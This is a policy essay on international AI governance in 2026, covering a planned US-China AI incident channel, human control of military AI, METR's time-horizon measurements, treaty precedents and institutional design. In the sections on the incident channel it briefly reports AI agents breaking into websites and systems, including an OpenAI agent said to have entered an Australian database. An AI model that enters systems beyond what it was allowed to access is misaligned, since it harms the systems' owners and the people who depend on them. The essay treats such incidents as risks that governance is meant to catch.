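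After the summit, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, put the two announcements side by side, which are almost identical except that the White House called the technology super intelligence and China called it AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

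VietNamNet reported that neither government had explained what counts as an AI incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it. Trump said he would not share American advances because the United States was so far ahead. He also said he and Xi had spent little time on AI, mostly discussing his new name for it. By 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

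The usefulness of the planned US-China AI incident channel will depend on what triggers an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If only serious harm triggered an alert, an agent that broke into a system without damaging it might go unreported. Officials would send more alerts if break-ins also counted, and could learn of a dangerous pattern earlier.

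Triolo also pointed out that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal law requiring this of frontier developers. California's law allows 15 days for most reports, and an AI agent could cause damage in China before a report is due.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He wanted them to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up direct alerts, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

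Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, and Bessent described it in two ways. In one version, humans would take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation could begin without a human, but a drone could still choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

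Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that it was good to have safeguards, "at least on a minimum basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

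The talks took place during a dispute over chips. Three days before the leaders met, the United States announced the new licence rules for data centres in other countries, and China objected. The AI talks continued despite this, which is a good sign for the channel. But they still depend on a fragile relationship. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

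### Whether a deal between the two would help everyone else

A deal between the United States and China could become the core of a wider framework. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew similarly from identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967. Other governments won changes, including a duty to negotiate on disarmament, and nearly every country eventually joined. If American and Chinese officials agreed on what counts as an AI incident, the UN could use the same definition for its reporting system. The Center on International Cooperation saw the two-country deal, the coalitions of willing states and the UN's work as separate efforts that might eventually come together at the UN.

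The channel could also reduce the pressure to race. In the game described earlier, when the disaster is very bad, a state should be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too. Regular warnings about accidents would give each government some evidence of how seriously the other takes the danger. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that talks could build confidence and help both sides understand the risks. He also thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

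Other countries have reason to worry that the two powers will stop there. The channel as Triolo describes it would carry alerts about break-ins in the United States or China. An agent that entered an Australian database, as one from OpenAI did, might not trigger an alert, and the announcements include no promise to warn Australia. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, so both governments have a reason to keep their alerts secret from everyone else.

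A private arrangement would also suit American policy, because the White House could show that it takes accidents seriously without accepting any role for the UN. China has more reason to involve the UN, which it wants to be the main channel for AI governance, but it might value a direct line to Washington more. If the two countries later agreed on real limits, they could design them to protect their own lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

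For now the deal is too limited to replace a wider framework. It does not restrict what either country may build, and it leaves the other 191 UN members as exposed as before. Those countries could ask for a published definition of an AI incident and a promise to warn any country whose systems an AI agent has entered. Both additions would demand little of the United States and China. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which several of the governments most likely to ask will also attend.

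## Whether international bodies can act quickly enough

Diplomats may need months to agree on even a shared definition of an AI incident, and AI models will improve in the meantime. Guterres has given governments a year for a whole framework. According to Berliner Zeitung, he said in Bridgetown that the institutions that states founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped for the shift of power to a few companies. Amodei complained in a June 2026 essay about the "slow and rickety policy apparatus" that has to deal with AI, Business Standard reported.

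### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from the non-profit METR. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and estimates the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which the time horizon of leading systems doubled every four to seven months.

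In a year, task length grows 3.3-fold at the slower rate (about 1.7 doublings) and 8-fold at the faster rate (three doublings). If leading models could do 12-hour tasks when talks on Guterres's framework began, they could do tasks of about 40 to 96 hours by his deadline.

The estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the last rate, it would grow 17-fold in a year. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

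The growth rate is better established than any single model's score. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could raise or lower the models' scores by a factor of 2.3.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are less messy than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

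Data from inside AI companies suggest that this difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the tasks that employees give to AI and found an 80% success rate for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean that it reached the same level on real work about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months, later. Naam found that improvement on real work was slower than this at OpenAI, so the delay could be longer.

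*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, including harder and more open-ended tasks such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

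The length of the tasks a model can complete is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. A model with a short time horizon might still explain how to make a virus, and one with a long horizon might have good safeguards. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also calculated that models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Negotiators can conclude that models will be considerably more capable by the time talks end, but not that the risk will be 3.3 or 8 times as high.

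Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps build AI. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. At that pace, a one-year negotiation would span almost two years of progress at the old rate.

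### How long earlier agreements took

States have sometimes agreed on rules within a year, and sometimes failed to after more than a decade:

| Agreement | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of nuclear accidents | April 1986: Chernobyl disaster | October 1986: convention takes effect | 6 months |
| Financial Action Task Force | July 1989: the G7 sets it up | April 1990: first recommendations | 9 months |
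| Landmine treaty | October 1996: Canada calls for a ban | December 1997: 122 states sign | 14 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953: President Eisenhower proposes it | July 1957: its statute takes effect | 3 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | January 1982: formal talks begin | September 1987: states adopt it | 5 years 8 months |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014: first talks in Geneva | No binding rules by November 2026 | Over 12 years |

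The nuclear accident convention is the closest precedent for sharing AI incident reports. It requires a state to warn others if an accident could spread radioactive material across a border, and it does not limit what anyone may build. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had staff and draft guidelines, and the convention needed only three states to join before it took effect. But governments agreed to it only after the Chernobyl disaster, when Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted there had been an accident.

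The Financial Action Task Force acted quickly because it began with a small group and made recommendations that no parliament had to ratify. Canada secured a landmine ban by setting a deadline about as short as Guterres's and leaving a forum where any government could block a decision, but this left the treaty without the United States, China and Russia.

Negotiations to protect the ozone layer were slow until new evidence and the prospect of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals sped them up. Scientists first warned about the chemicals in 1974, but the Vienna Convention of March 1985 still set no limits on them. Two months later, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol within 30 months of the Vienna Convention.

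International negotiations tend to take longer when more countries take part. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. But the later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay.

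The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, take place under a weapons convention with 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. In November 2026 seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 states supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, and that accord may not be binding.

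The weapons talks in Geneva are held back mainly because the countries that would have to give something up can still prevent a decision. Slowness is a smaller part of the problem, though Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) as saying, "Diplomats are very slow." Talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits on landmines before Canada's ban, which willing governments completed in 14 months once opponents could no longer block them. The United States or China could likewise block limits on frontier AI in any body where it has a veto. At the Panel's rates, AI's time horizon would grow 11- to 64-fold during the two extra years of weapons talks.

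### Acting before the evidence is complete

Even with faster diplomacy, governments would still face what the Panel calls the evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Their tests also go out of date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once most models pass a test easily, regulators can no longer use it to tell very capable models apart.

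Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents a disaster that would cost $100 billion. Experts disagree about whether the chance of disaster this year is 0.1% or 10%. If it is 0.1%, acting now costs $0.9 billion more than it saves on average. If it is 10%, waiting costs $9 billion more than it saves on average. Acting early therefore looks sensible unless the government is very confident in the lower figure. But if the safeguard costs $50 billion a year, it costs more than it saves on average at either figure.

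Early rules are therefore easier to defend when they are cheap and governments can reverse them. Incident reporting requirements meet both conditions, unlike a ban on most advanced training. Someone who expects human extinction would put the cost of disaster far above $100 billion and could justify much more expensive measures.

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that advises governments to focus less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to adapt. For example, a hospital that can treat patients without its computers is safer whether a criminal or an AI agent shuts them down. Each country can prepare this way without waiting for a treaty.

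### Rules that can keep up

Governments can save time by deciding in advance what they will do when new evidence arrives. Norway and Finland want states to meet when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A government that thinks a threshold is many years away gives up little by agreeing to it now, so governments may be easier to persuade before the danger is close.

It is hard to know when a model has crossed the threshold. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, but with a margin of uncertainty from 5 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this model was above it. States could treat the threshold as crossed whenever the upper end of the estimate passed it. That would cause more false alarms, which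 would do little harm if an alarm only led to a meeting but a lot if it stopped a company's work.

A treaty can also put technical details in an annex that members may change without ratifying a new text. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member after six months. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower its limit on training computation as models become more efficient to train. But the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

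Amending a treaty's annexes is not always quick. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its list of chemicals, but its members took 20 months after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, to add the family of poisons used there.

International bodies can act much faster through emergency meetings. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force met and issued recommendations against terrorist financing. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. An emergency meeting on AI would work better if governments had already agreed on some actions, such as cutting off a model's access to hospitals and power grids.

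Another option is to start with a framework convention and add stricter protocols later. This worked for ozone, but the climate convention's Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to Cihon and colleagues. A framework convention on AI would therefore save time only if the countries that build frontier models were willing to accept stricter protocols afterward.

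### One body or several

Governments must also decide whether to put these powers in one organisation. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree, since trade has one dominant body and environmental policy has hundreds of overlapping agreements. They argue that a central AI body would have more authority, make it easier to keep policies consistent, and save money. Kenya, for example, could send its few AI experts to one set of meetings instead of dividing them between New York, Geneva and Shanghai.

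Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they do not destroy ozone, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members did not agree to phase them down until 2016. AI rules could conflict similarly if one organisation promoted open-weight models for development while another tried to keep criminals from obtaining dangerous models.

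A single body would also leave less room for forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever organisation suits them best. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite developing countries' protests. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock, as it did for the landmine ban.

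The main drawbacks of centralisation are slowness and brittleness. A central body takes longer to set up, and companies may find it easier to lobby one organisation than ten. If it fails, nothing else is in place to do its work. It also has to choose between strict rules, which keep some countries out, and weaker rules that let every country join. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the design, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

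Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a set of overlapping institutions was more likely than a single one. Roberts, Hine and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), preferred strengthening existing institutions, because rivalry between states would make it hard to create a powerful new one. Both papers expected AI governance to remain fragmented for the time being, and it has. The UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe, WAICO and the Paris Call's signatories all now have their own AI rules or plans.

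Overlap between bodies is more useful for some tasks than for others. If ten institutes test the same model, one may find a danger that the other nine missed. But incident reports lose value when different bodies record them in incompatible formats. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain separate incident databases, which could stay separate but would need a common format.

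### Whether a weak start helps or gives false comfort

A weak framework could make matters worse by letting governments claim they had dealt with the danger. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution can become "a blockade against better efforts". The autonomous weapons talks show how this might happen. In 2021 the parties failed to agree on binding limits but still declared their convention the right forum, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Campaigners called the forum a dead end and wanted willing states to go ahead elsewhere. Five years later, the talks continue in the same forum.

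Supporters of starting early reply that cooperation can deepen over time. The Vienna Convention committed its members to little more than research and sharing information, but it gave them a place to negotiate when the ozone hole appeared. World trade rules also began with a modest agreement among a few countries. If officials had exchanged AI incident reports for several years, they would know whom to call in a crisis and which reports to trust.

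These examples make weak beginnings look better than they usually are, because people remember the agreements that grew. The climate convention also started with general promises, and global emissions kept rising for decades. Cooperation on ozone deepened after new evidence convinced governments and after companies saw a way to adapt. Regular meetings helped governments act on that evidence, but probably would not have produced the limits on their own.

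Governments could guard against a false sense of security by adding a sunset clause, which would end the AI framework on a fixed date unless they renewed it. This would force them to ask whether it was working, but a government that disliked the framework could end it by refusing to renew. The Montreal Protocol avoids this risk because its limits stay in force. Its members must reassess those limits against the latest science at least every four years, but that interval would be far too long for AI.
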